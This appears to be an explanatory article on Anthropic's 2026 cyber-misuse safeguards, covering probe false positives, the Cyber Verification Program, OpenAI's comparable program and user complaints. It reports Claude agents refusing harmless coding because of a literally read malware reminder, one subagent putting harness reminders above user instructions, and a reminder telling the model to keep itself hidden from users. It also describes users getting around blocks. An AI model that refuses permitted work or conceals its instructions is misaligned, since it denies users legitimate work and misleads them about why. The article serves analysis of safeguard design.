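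Running the probe on an extra graphics processor (GPU) reduced the amount of text Beam could produce by 0.6% when 64 people used it at once. When the probe shared a GPU with Beam, the reduction was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice the added delay, so the extra computation is a minor obstacle to using probes, and false positives are a harder problem.

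### Why most flags can be wrong

A probe with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags if harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 requests Claude receives are harmful, and that the probe catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag 950 harmful requests and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 16% of its 5,945 flags would be correct.

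So about five out of six blocked users have done nothing wrong, even though the probe correctly passes 99.5% of harmless requests. Harmless requests are so much more common that the 0.5% wrongly flagged outnumber the harmful requests the probe catches. The share of requests that are harmful, called the base rate, is 0.1% here. If it were 1%, about 66% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

The company can move the threshold. A higher one means fewer flags of both kinds, and a lower one means more. The middle row below is the probe from the example, and the other two rows show what it might do at other thresholds:

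| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 500 | 62% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 29,970 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 150 more harmful requests, with about 30 extra false positives for each. Lowering it from medium to low catches another 40, with about 620 extra false positives for each. Whether this is worth it depends on how much damage a missed request could do. Frustrating 620 programmers might be acceptable to stop a request that could help someone shut down a hospital, but probably not to stop one that would help a beginner deface a website.

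This also helps to explain Anthropic's three categories. Harmless requests for ransomware are very rare, so blocking all ransomware requests hurts hardly anyone. Most people who look for vulnerabilities have a good reason, so a block would mainly affect harmless users even if the classifier always identified the activity correctly. High-risk dual use is the difficult category because it has many harmless users and the possible damage is also large.

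Alfano and colleagues measured the same trade-off in tests of their probe and Kimi K3. They ran each on 1,000 harmful requests and the 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, using two thresholds. They had chosen the thresholds on other data, so that one flagged at most 1% of the harmless conversations there and the other at most 5%.

| Detector and setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | Harmless programming sessions flagged |
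|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1% setting | 67.6% | 2.00% | 0.09% |
| Probe, 5% setting | 78.7% | 5.73% | 0.56% |
| Kimi K3, 1% setting | 57.6% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K3, 5% setting | 75.5% | 2.93% | 0.03% |

At the 5% setting, the probe caught 11 percentage points more of the harmful requests than at the 1% setting, but flagged almost three times as many harmless questions. It caught a far smaller share of these single requests than of the harmful chunks in long conversations, the kind of data it had trained on. Kimi K3 caught somewhat fewer harmful requests than the probe but also flagged fewer harmless questions. It flagged only one of the 750 harmless questions (0.13%), so its true false-positive rate could easily be several times higher.

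The strengths of the two detectors suggest why companies combine them. In the invented example, suppose that a language model checks the 5,945 flagged requests, confirming 95% of the harmful ones and clearing 90% of the harmless ones. About 900 harmful and 500 harmless requests remain flagged. The share of correct flags rises from 16% to 64%, and the language model reads only 0.6% of the traffic, but the system now catches 90% of the harmful requests instead of 95%. The calculation optimistically assumes that the second detector is as accurate on requests the first wrongly flagged as it is on others. In practice, the second may well flag many of the same harmless requests.

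False positives are a bigger problem in long sessions, because an AI agent may take a hundred steps on a program and one flag can interrupt all of the work. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, about 39% of harmless hundred-step sessions would include at least one. In reality the chances are not independent, because a session about cooking will probably never trigger a flag and one about memory errors may trigger several. The burden therefore falls mostly on people who work on subjects close to hacking. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by whole conversations for this reason, so the 5% refers to interrupted sessions rather than single steps.

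The scores Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7 with the blocks on do not show how often the blocks stop harmless work. Most of the public evidence on that comes from users' complaints.

Anthropic also planned to use what it learned from Opus 4.7 to extend its detection of cyber misuse. Some evidence supports the idea that a company can learn these lessons only from a real release. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe did worse on conversations from actual use than on ones they had generated artificially, and that it was still improving when they ran out of labelled examples.

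## The Cyber Verification Program from April to September 2026

Anthropic can't tell from the text of a request whether a security tester or an attacker sent it, so applicants to the Cyber Verification Program told the company who they were and what they wanted to use Claude for. Anthropic then decided whether to lift some of the blocks. The program was free, and until early October 2026 it had only one level of access.

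The program began with Opus 4.7 and grew to cover Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's later help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It did not cover Claude Mythos.

### Applying, and what approval changed

Anthropic announced the program for security professionals, but on 20 April the application form, *Cyber Use Case*, was open to anyone "experiencing cyber blocks" on work they believed to be legitimate. Anthropic had offered a form with the same name before Opus 4.7 came out, so the program probably grew out of an existing exemption process.

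The security blog jcmunera advised people who used Claude in security assessments, even if only to write reports, to apply immediately rather than wait until they were blocked, because verified status would probably matter more as Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

Anthropic seems to have asked applicants for more information over time. In May, it asked how they accessed Claude, what defensive work they did, and whether they would avoid prohibited uses, according to AppSec Santa, a security newsletter whose author filled in the form. By mid-July, Anthropic's direct customers applied through an online portal that only an organization's administrators could open. In September, applicants using the portal also had to provide a government photo ID and publicly verifiable evidence, according to the German blogger van de Meer (2026) in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*.

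It is unclear when Anthropic added the ID check. The newsletter's description of the form in May doesn't mention an ID, so the check probably came later. *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page from late August, describes identity and business checks that Anthropic was introducing for "a few use cases" through a firm called Persona.

Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. Approval applied to an organization ID, the number that identifies a customer account. Individuals could apply because one-person accounts also have an ID, but approval covered the account rather than the person. If the penetration tester's employer was approved and the tester logged in at home with a private account, the blocks still applied to that account.

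Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail of 2 September that its recipient published, states that approval lifted the default block on dual-use work such as "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases". (In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products.) The exemption covered only the uses the applicant had described, and Anthropic could narrow or revoke it.

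It isn't clear how Anthropic enforced that limit. Since there was only one level of access, it may have switched off the high-risk dual-use block for the whole account and relied on monitoring to detect use outside the customer's description.

Prohibited uses stayed blocked. The e-mail lists examples such as mass data exfiltration, ransomware, and command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct machines they have already broken into. Red teams also run such infrastructure when they imitate attackers. By Anthropic's description, an approved red-teamer could get help breaking into a machine but not building the system that controls it afterwards.

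Members also had to let Anthropic store their requests and Claude's responses. This gave Anthropic the records it needed to check that members did what they had said they would. Storage could be a problem for a penetration tester, whose requests may describe unpatched flaws in a client's systems. In April the form excluded organizations with zero data retention and referred them to a sales representative. By July, Anthropic let customers who used its API, the interface through which programs call the model, set up a separate workspace with storage turned on.

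On the July help page, Anthropic said that it would occasionally turn down eligible applicants and that approved users might still be blocked. It told users to check, before appealing, that they were signed in to the approved organization and that their activity wasn't a prohibited use. In the September e-mail, Anthropic also offered a form for reporting false positives and promised that staff would review the specific block.

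### Clouds, platforms and the API

Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider or inside another company's programming tool, and the program reached only some of them.

| How the customer accessed Claude | July 2026 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Could apply | Could apply |
| Microsoft Foundry | Could apply | Could apply |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | Not available |
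| Google Cloud | Not available on Vertex AI | Could apply |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Not mentioned | Could apply |
| Another company's product | Depended on that company | Depended on that company |

The July column comes from Anthropic's help page and the September column from van de Meer.

It is unclear whether the program covered Bedrock and Vertex in April. An error message from that month told users to apply "based on how you use Claude", so Anthropic already treated access routes differently. Neither the message nor the introduction to the April form named a cloud service, and the only exclusion the introduction mentioned was zero data retention. Bedrock and Vertex may well have been left out from the start, but this is a guess based on Anthropic adding routes over the summer rather than removing them.

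Anthropic later gave a reason for excluding Bedrock. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the program required by default. If the same was true in July, it would explain the exclusion. It also fits with the storage requirement, because reviewers can only examine exchanges that have been stored.

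An announcement from NopSec, a security company, seems to contradict the help page. NopSec wrote that Anthropic had accepted it into the program through its use of Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS. Amazon customers can reach Claude through either service, but Anthropic treats them separately. Most likely, the approval applied only to the Claude Platform on AWS and NopSec conflated the two services, though Anthropic may have made an exception.

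Users of other companies' products had more difficulty getting access. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a user of the code editor Cursor described filling in Anthropic's form and being told to ask Cursor. Cursor replied that it was working on access and would offer it to enterprise teams first. By late June it was doing so, according to a copy of its documentation in Tech Dev Notes' *Cyber Safeguards* (2026). The documentation said approved groups could use Claude "without cyber safeguards", but if Anthropic's rules applied, prohibited uses would still be blocked.

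A user of GitHub Copilot, another programming tool, described the same problem in a discussion titled *github copilot organization id for Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. The user wanted to apply but had no Anthropic organization ID to enter. Someone replied that Anthropic's customer was GitHub, so the user had no account that Anthropic could exempt, and suggested buying access from Anthropic directly. The replies seem to come from other users, but they fit Anthropic's rules. Exempting GitHub's account would presumably have lifted the block for every Copilot user, whether Anthropic had vetted them or not.

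A customer also complained on GitHub that an approved exemption had no effect when using Claude through the API. SC Media, summarizing The Register, listed this among the problems users reported in April. The complaint is believable, but it doesn't show that the API ignored exemptions in general. Anthropic treats a Claude subscription and an account on its developer console, where API customers get their keys, as separate organizations. A customer whose subscription was approved would therefore still be blocked, by design, when using a key from the console account. A technical fault could also explain the complaint, and the one-line summary doesn't include enough detail to tell which it was.

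### What applicants reported

In April, the red-teamer Helton (2026) wrote in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that he was blocked after a fairly mild request, which asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings of Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. He applied to the program, and Anthropic approved him a few days later. He thought the check "wasn't exactly robust" and reported that Claude Code still carried out a task in the prohibited category after his approval.

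The AppSec Santa author applied around 20 May. He had been studying a worm that spread through a tampered version of a Bitwarden password tool and searched the victim's machine for logged-in AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. When he asked Claude Code to explain how the worm stole access tokens, he received a block notice with a link to the program. He submitted the form at noon and received approval at 3:27 p.m. the same day. When he asked again, he got the technical breakdown.

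This is the clearest evidence that approval worked as Anthropic described. He reconstructed his original question from memory, so the wording may have differed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain why he went from a block to a full answer on the day he was approved. Approval doesn't unlock prohibited uses such as developing a worm, so the classifier had presumably treated analyzing one as high-risk dual use.

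He called the first group of members "still tiny", citing three companies that had announced their acceptance in May (Lyrie.ai, IRONSCALES and MIND) and his own approval. Public announcements are a poor way to count members, because Helton had been a member since April without appearing on the list, and many security teams would rather not advertise which tools they use.

By September, applicants had to provide more information. Van de Meer applied on 26 September, after the classifier on Opus 5.5 interrupted a Claude Code session in which he wasn't planning any offensive security work. He showed his ID, answered questions about his work, and gave his public profiles and the blog he has run since 2003 as evidence. He didn't resent the block, and wrote that he would have worried more if it hadn't existed.

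The title of his post implies that Anthropic approved him. It is less clear how much the approval helped with Opus 5.5, the model that had interrupted him, because Anthropic does not list it among the models in the single-level program.

These accounts probably make the program look better than it was, because vendors like to announce their acceptance and few people blog about being rejected. In June, yurukusa (2026), an unofficial guide for Claude Code users, claimed that appeals to the program often ended in an automatic rejection for individual developers. This secondhand generalization deserves little weight, especially since the author of AppSec Santa was accepted as a one-person research practice. But three or four successful applicants are too few to refute it, and Anthropic's July help page gave no acceptance rate.

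### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had been verifying defenders since February, two months before Anthropic's program opened. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published two days before Opus 4.7 was released, announced that the company would expand its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to decline fewer security requests.

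Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted it with Anthropic's approach. The contrast was fair on 14 April, when Anthropic's best-known measure was giving Mythos Preview to partners it had picked. It was much weaker two days later, when Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program. AppSec Santa wrongly presented OpenAI as adopting restricted access two weeks after Anthropic's program launched. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers from the start.

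In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described two levels of access above the default. Members of the ordinary program used GPT-5.5 with looser classifiers. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When asked for an exploit, GPT-5.5 with default safeguards declined or triggered a flag. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber did. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they show the limits it intended but not how reliably the models stayed within them.

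| | Anthropic's program | OpenAI's program, May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Organizations, including one-person accounts | Individuals and organizations, by separate routes |
| Checks | Description of the work; by September also photo ID and public evidence | Identity checks; questions about the applicant's organization and planned work |
| Levels above the default | One | Two |
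| Penetration testing and red-teaming | Included | Mainly for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could need further approval |
| Examples of what stayed blocked | Ransomware, mass data exfiltration, command-and-control infrastructure | Credential theft, deploying malware, exploiting third parties' systems |
| Data storage | Required | Zero data retention not included by default |

OpenAI's list of what stayed blocked is for GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access.

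On paper, a single approval from Anthropic allowed more offensive work than OpenAI's ordinary access level did. An independent penetration tester could get Anthropic's approval in an afternoon, while OpenAI allowed most of that work only on a model in limited preview. OpenAI's ordinary level was enough for someone who analyzed malware or checked patches.

Anthropic's e-mail mentions only the blocks on the account, so Claude could presumably still refuse a member's request. OpenAI also loosened its classifiers, but for the top level it retrained the model as well, which should reduce both refusals and blocks.

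OpenAI was stricter about account security. From 1 June it required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. Organizations could instead confirm that their own login systems did so. Anthropic's July help page listed no comparable requirement. OpenAI also stated in June that members could use the program only for internal work, not in products for their customers.

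OpenAI has since renamed the program Daybreak. As of 30 November, according to OpenAI, individuals could apply for its lower tier, Blue, but only business and enterprise organizations could apply for the upper tier, Red.

### Does verifying defenders work?

One of the two arguments for the program is that misuse is riskier when Anthropic knows who is asking. An attacker with an anonymous account risks only the account, and can open another. To get an exemption, he has to supply a name and a plausible history of security work, and let Anthropic keep a record of everything he asks for. Helton compared this to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their customers, learn what activity is normal for each, and watch the risky ones more closely. He also wondered whether Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from lawsuits. That might well be part of the motive, but the checks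 would deter attackers either way.

An attacker could get around verification by stealing or buying an approved account, or by passing a weak check. Even a perfect ID check establishes only who the tester is, not whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. An approved tester could therefore use the same exploit on a system nobody had hired them to test.

A defender of the program can argue that the check only has to make misuse harder and easier to trace. Anthropic stores requests, so it can notice when a member who described web testing suddenly asks about door locks, and cut them off. This works reasonably well when members have given their real names. It works less well for stolen accounts, because the name leads to the victim, so OpenAI's login requirement matters there. Drawing the line at live targets, as OpenAI does, also partly addresses the problem of permission, since an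 exploit that has only run on a test server hasn't hurt anyone yet.

The other claim is that vetted defenders keep their tools. The worm analysis and the speed of that approval support it. However, members still hit some blocks, and many people never applied because they used Copilot or Bedrock. These problems limit the program's reach, but if the blocks are going to exist anyway, an exemption that helps some defenders is better than none. The dispute is therefore about whether the blocks are worth having.

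Critics of the safeguards argue that attackers can use another model. Tim Becker made this argument before the program opened, and later events gave it some support. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer whom Claude stopped in November from checking his own project. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and an attacker could have switched just as easily.

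The best reply is that attackers who switch to another model need one that is just as capable. GLM 5.3 could finish a search for simple flaws, but that doesn't mean it could do what Mythos Preview did to Firefox. As long as the strongest models are ahead of the freely available ones, blocks on them deny attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose of Project Glasswing in these terms, as a window of time before similar models reach malicious actors.

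This reply is much stronger for Mythos-class models than for Opus 4.7, which rarely produced a complete exploit. Blocking Opus 4.7's help did little to hinder skilled attackers, though it may have done more to stop beginners. Most of the benefit had to come from what Anthropic learned, and security professionals lost time to the experiment in the meantime.

Another concern is that independent researchers are hard to verify, since they may have neither the business registration nor the clients that a penetration-testing firm has. AppSec Santa concluded from the program's early members that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization, such as published write-ups or conference talks.

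His own approval is the best evidence that independents could get in, and van de Meer's is probably another example. But both had a public body of work. A student who has published nothing, or a tester whose contracts forbid discussing past jobs, can show little besides an ID. An ID may be enough to deter misuse, but it's poor evidence that someone is a defender.

In August Anthropic described a way to help some of these people without verifying them. It argued that direct access to a model carries the greatest risk, because a user can steer the model towards harm. In its view, the risk is much lower if the user only receives a finished product such as a patch. Its Claude Security service takes this approach. It scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns flaws and suggested fixes. However, the service was open only to customers on Enterprise plans, so it would not have helped a student.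 It also would not have helped the tester with the door lock, who needs the exploit.

The last objection is that a private company shouldn't decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI made a version of this objection in April, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria and automated checks to replace manual decisions.

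In practice, OpenAI also decides whom to approve. According to its June help page, approval was not automatic, and reviewers considered, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a highly subjective criterion. Any company that blocks some requests and exempts some customers has to choose whom to exempt. The alternatives are to block those requests for everyone, which most security professionals would like even less, or to block them for no one, which would mean giving up on stopping misuse.

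So the complaint is stronger as an objection to how Anthropic made its decisions than to the fact that Anthropic made them. In July an applicant needed a "legitimate defensive purpose", which the help page did not define. Rejected applicants could appeal only to Anthropic, and without published criteria it would have been hard for them to argue that the company had applied its criteria wrongly.

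## Refusals of harmless requests after the launch

Anthropic set up the Cyber Verification Program for people whose security work triggered the blocks. But many of the people who complained after Opus 4.7's release did no security work. One was building a web calculator and another a factory work scheduler, and neither had any reason to ask for an exemption.

Users called nearly all of these stops refusals, but some were classifier blocks, some were the model's own decisions, and a few may have been ordinary software faults. Anthropic can reduce mistaken blocks by retraining the classifier or raising its threshold, but that won't help if the model has misread an instruction.

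The table lists the main cases from the first two weeks. The messages rarely showed what had triggered them, so the last column is an inference.

| Reported | Product and model | Task | What the user saw | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 April | Cursor, Opus 4.7 | Factory scheduler, web calculator, "hello!" | "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy" | Cyber classifier, reacting to the rest of the project |
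| April | Cursor, probably Opus 4.7 | Changing a setting from true to false | The same message | The same, or a fault |
| 17 April or soon after | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Authorized bug bounty work | Work that ran on 15 April stopped running | Cyber classifier |
| By 18 April | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Routine programming | "Own bug file — not malware." | Claude Code's standing instruction on malware |
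| By 19 April | Claude Code 2.1.111, apparently Opus 4.7 | Five subagents editing one project | Three declined, citing a system instruction | The same instruction |
| By 23 April | Claude Code, model uncertain | Structural biology | Usage-policy error | Classifier for biological weapons |
| By 23 April | Claude Code, model uncertain | Cybersecurity text | Usage-policy error | Cyber classifier |
| By 23 April | Claude Code, model uncertain | PDF of a toy advertisement, prompts in Russian | Usage-policy error | Unknown |
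| 26 April | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Reviewing Firefox settings | Claude Code would not continue | Cyber classifier |
| Late April | Claude Managed Agents, model not named | Generating code for an employer | The agent found no malware, then quit | The standing instruction on malware |

### Blocks on every request in Cursor

The most extreme reports came from people who used Claude through the code editor Cursor. The first poster in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* had worked on an internal software project with Opus 4.6 for weeks, but every action produced an error with Opus 4.7. The person with the factory scheduler switched to GPT after even the message "hello!" failed.

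The posts are undated, but some error reports include the build date of the user's Cursor editor. The latest build date is 19 April, so people were still getting the error at least three days after the launch. Cursor's software recorded the error as expected and not worth retrying, which suggests a deliberate stop rather than a crash.

A reply on Cursor's behalf said that the message came from Anthropic and that Cursor could not influence the decision. It said harmless messages could fail because the filter looked at the whole conversation and the code in the project. In a second thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor reported "a lot of false positives on legit code". It advised users to remove files about logins, encryption or networking from what the editor sent to the model. It also offered to tell Anthropic what a user's project was about,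 as a sign of a false positive.

Cursor can see errors across all its customers, so this is the best outside evidence that the problem was widespread. Its explanation of the cause is weaker evidence, because Cursor can't see inside Anthropic's classifiers and had an interest in directing angry customers elsewhere. The error message doesn't identify the cause either, because the Usage Policy covers many subjects besides hacking. Some Claude Code users had received a more specific message in early April, which mentioned "violative cyber content".

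Still, the explanation fits what is known about probes. A probe can score a greeting very differently after an hour of work on login code than in a new conversation. The files Cursor lists as risky also cover the subjects that are easiest to mistake for an attack.

One poster in the first thread was working on software that analyzes surveillance footage. Opus 4.7 proposed a plan, but the poster's reply, "Go ahead.", kept failing. The project contained an old test prompt that used one bias to counter another, and the poster thought this might have looked like an attempt to make the system unfair. The poster added a paragraph about the purpose of the work, which seemed to solve the problem, and concluded that the block had been right but badly explained.

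A probe could behave this way. That would be awkward for Anthropic, because an attacker can also claim good intentions. But this is one person's experience, and the first poster found the advice useless, describing the prompts as "so incredibly innocuous I don't even know what I could say".

Some reports are harder to explain by a classifier flagging text. One user suspected Cursor itself, because the error appeared when the model tried to open a file or ask the user a question. Opening a file adds text that a classifier might flag, but asking a question adds very little. In a third thread, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user got the error when changing a setting from true to false or writing "Hello, world!". The error became more frequent, even when the user repeated the same prompt.

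A classifier should give the same text the same score, or nearly the same, each time. But the repeated prompts may have been part of a growing conversation, so that the classifier read different text each time. Anthropic might also have changed its threshold in the meantime, and another user wrote that there had been no problem the day before. The report is also somewhat unreliable, because it lists the model as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", and Opus 4.5 is an older model.

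A fault that affected every Cursor request seems unlikely, because some people were blocked only part of the time. Cursor was also giving advice for individual projects, which would make little sense if the model had stopped working for everyone. A narrower fault is possible. The obvious check would have been to send "hello!" in a new conversation with no project open, but the posters did not mention trying this.

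A deployment fault did affect Claude Code on launch day. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), a version released on 16 April fixed an error that had displayed Opus 4.7 as "temporarily unavailable" in one of the program's modes. Few people probably confused this fault with the refusals, because its message does not mention the Usage Policy.

### Biology, Russian prompts and a toy advertisement

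On 23 April The Register reported on complaints that Claude Code users had filed on GitHub. The cases varied widely and included work in computational structural biology, a PDF of a toy advertisement, prompts written in Russian and a cybersecurity text.

SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of that article, attributes the surge in false positives to an updated "Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) classifier". Anthropic has developed classifiers for particular dangers, although that name suggests a single program that enforces all of the company's rules. The classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are older than the cyber blocks.

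The biology case probably involves those older classifiers. Structural biologists study the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and they use the same methods on harmless proteins as on toxins and viruses, so they would face the same dual-use problem as penetration testers. The Cyber Verification Program would not help them, because it lifts only cyber blocks.

The website AI Productivity reported that Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Claude model, handled biology, virology and cybersecurity content that made Opus 4.7 cut off the conversation. If this is right, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4.7 on several subjects. The article is weak evidence because it is undated and relies on unnamed users. It also says the filter doesn't use the conversation's history, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's explanation and with the reports of harmless follow-up messages failing.

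The refusal involving cybersecurity text is the easiest to explain, and the classifier may have worked as intended. SC Media describes the flagged material as content for a cybersecurity lab, where students typically practice attacks on systems built for that purpose. Exploit instructions count as high-risk dual use even in a classroom, so the teacher needs an exemption rather than a more accurate classifier.

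The other two cases are harder to explain. If most of the Russian text in a probe's training examples came from criminals, training could make the probe more likely to flag any Russian text. A PDF opened as raw data contains long runs of unreadable characters, which slightly resemble the disguised code in malware. Both explanations are guesses, and people outside Anthropic can't rule out that the toy advertisement triggered a classifier for a different subject.

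These cases may not all have involved Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April. Complaints had been rising since October 2025, and Claude Code users were already running into cyber blocks ten days before the launch. SC Media published its examples a week after the launch but gives no dates for them.

At least one complaint after the launch was about an older model, Opus 4.6. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* describes a GitHub issue filed by a bug bounty participant who had included the authorization in the conversation. The work ran on Opus 4.6 on 15 April but failed on the same model on 17 April. The participant concluded that Anthropic had also applied the new safeguards to the older model.

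The timing makes the report plausible, but Opus 4.6 already had cyber blocks by early April, so Anthropic may have tightened existing safeguards rather than added new ones. Cursor's advice to switch back to Opus 4.6 doesn't contradict the report, because Opus 4.6 could have become stricter and still been more lenient than Opus 4.7.

Ordinary computer maintenance can come close to security work, as a case from 26 April shows. ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026), a machine-written summary of a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, describes a user who asked Claude Code to review some Firefox settings and restyle the browser. Claude Code stopped when the user ran a script with an option that only displays its help text.

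The session's subject matter is a fairly plausible explanation for the trigger the user called "totally random". The script belongs to arkenfox, a public collection of Firefox settings for stronger privacy and security, so the session was full of text about disabling browser features and resisting tracking. A classifier that has learned to recognize the subject of browser security, and not just attacks on browsers, could easily flag that text. This would seem random to the user because the command that failed had nothing to do with the text that raised the classifier's score.

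### Claude Code's instruction about malware

Another group of complaints has little to do with classifiers. *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, posted no later than 18 April, reports that Opus 4.7 began every task with a remark such as "Own bug file — not malware." The model also refused to help the user, who paid $200 a month for Claude, with a program that reads web pages, because it treated the request as an attempt to get around security measures.

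The remarks must have come from the model, because a classifier doesn't write comments about the user's files. A standing instruction in Claude Code very probably prompted them. A language model can't open files itself, so a surrounding program, often called a harness, reads the file and passes the text to the model. Claude Code's harness added a reminder to that text that the model should consider whether the file was malware. The reminder included the sentence "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code."

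Rentier Digital quotes a different version of the reminder from the one in the GitHub issue it draws on, but in both versions the sentence about refusing does not repeat the condition that the file has to be malware. Most readers would assume that the condition still applies. A very literal reader would check the file, find it harmless and still refuse.

Some Claude agents took their instructions too literally. In a late April Hacker News thread titled *Regression*, a programmer described using Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude on Anthropic's own systems, to write code for an employer. The agent checked each file and confirmed that it was not malware, but then concluded that it was not allowed to write any code and quit. Anthropic charged for each of these sessions.

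Rentier Digital recounts a GitHub issue about Claude Code 2.1.111 that describes much the same thing. The user had split a job among five subagents, separate copies of the model that each handle part of a task. Two finished and three refused. One of the three explained that "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions". The reminder also included an instruction never to mention it to the user, so other people may have received a vague explanation and blamed their own prompts.

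Rentier Digital argues that the older model inferred the condition missing from the reminder, and that Opus 4.7 caused the problem by reading instructions more literally. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, presents the model's "precise attention to instructions" as an improvement, but warns that prompts written for earlier models could now produce "unexpected results". On that reading, the reminder, which Anthropic wrote, would be one of those prompts.

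Another user's report supports the theory. When that user asked for an explanation, the model described the reminder as two separate rules, one to check for malware and one not to change any code. Models don't always explain their own behavior reliably, but this explanation refers to text that was in the model's context, and it matches what the model did.

The first problem with the theory is that two of the five subagents finished the work, even though all five used the same model and prompt and received the reminder with every file they read. Rentier Digital calls the refusals deterministic and suggests that the results differed because of the choice of files and the length of the conversation. It seems more likely that the reminder is ambiguous and the model doesn't always interpret it the same way.

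Second, the problem appears to be older than Opus 4.7. According to Rentier Digital, Anthropic had marked an earlier issue about the same fault as fixed in version 2.1.92 of Claude Code, in February. The month can't be right, because Anthropic's changelog dates that version to 4 April, but that is still twelve days before Opus 4.7 came out. If users were reporting the same refusals before then, a more literal model may have made them more common but didn't introduce them.

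It is also unclear whether Anthropic fixed the problem. The changelog entries for version 2.1.92 and the versions released over the following two weeks do not mention the reminder. Companies don't list every change, so Anthropic may have released a fix without announcing it, and that fix may have covered only some of the ways the harness reads files. The title of the late-April thread calls the refusals a regression, meaning a fault that has come back.

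Giving Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same tasks, with and without the reminder, and counting the refusals would be an easy way to test the theory. Rentier Digital does not make this comparison and acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed its diagnosis. The article does suggest a sensible rewording of the reminder, which puts the condition first and tells the model to continue normally if the file is harmless.

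Anthropic did acknowledge a similar mistake from the same week, though it didn't involve refusals. In an account of recent faults in Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that on 16 April it had added an instruction telling the model to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made the model's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. The episode shows that a short standing instruction could have effects Anthropic didn't notice before release, and that some of the early anger at Opus 4.7 had a cause other than refusals.

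Users also complained about how many tokens the reminder used. In an older GitHub issue, which Rentier Digital cites, a developer reported recording the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic for 32 days and counting 10,040 reminders, none of them attached to malware. The article estimates the waste at about 5.3 million tokens a month. That would be more than 500 tokens per reminder, but the reminder is under fifty words long, so the estimate must include something else, perhaps the model rereading earlier reminders on later turns.

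The developer wasn't writing malware, so finding none is weak evidence against the check. A check aimed at a few malicious users will find nothing in almost everyone else's files. Several people in the *Regression* thread made versions of a stronger objection, that a general reminder is a poor way to carry out such a check. The reminder takes up space in the model's context window and leaves the model to decide what counts as malware from its impression of each file. One commenter stopped the checks by telling Claude that the code wasn't malware, which a malware author could also have tried.

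Based on available descriptions of the Cyber Verification Program, approval would not have stopped these refusals, because it changes which blocks apply to an account but does not change Claude Code's instructions. The sensible remedy was for Anthropic to rewrite the reminder.

### More complaints and a lower refusal rate

The Register counted two or three complaints a month about usage-policy errors in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026. That rise of at least tenfold does not necessarily mean that the classifiers had become ten times as likely to stop harmless work.

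The complaint count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because that requires knowing how many harmless requests people sent and how many of them Anthropic blocked. If ten times as many people were using Claude Code, the same error rate would produce about ten times as many complaints. Use of Claude Code grew over that period, but The Register's figures aren't enough to determine how much of the rise in complaints this explains.

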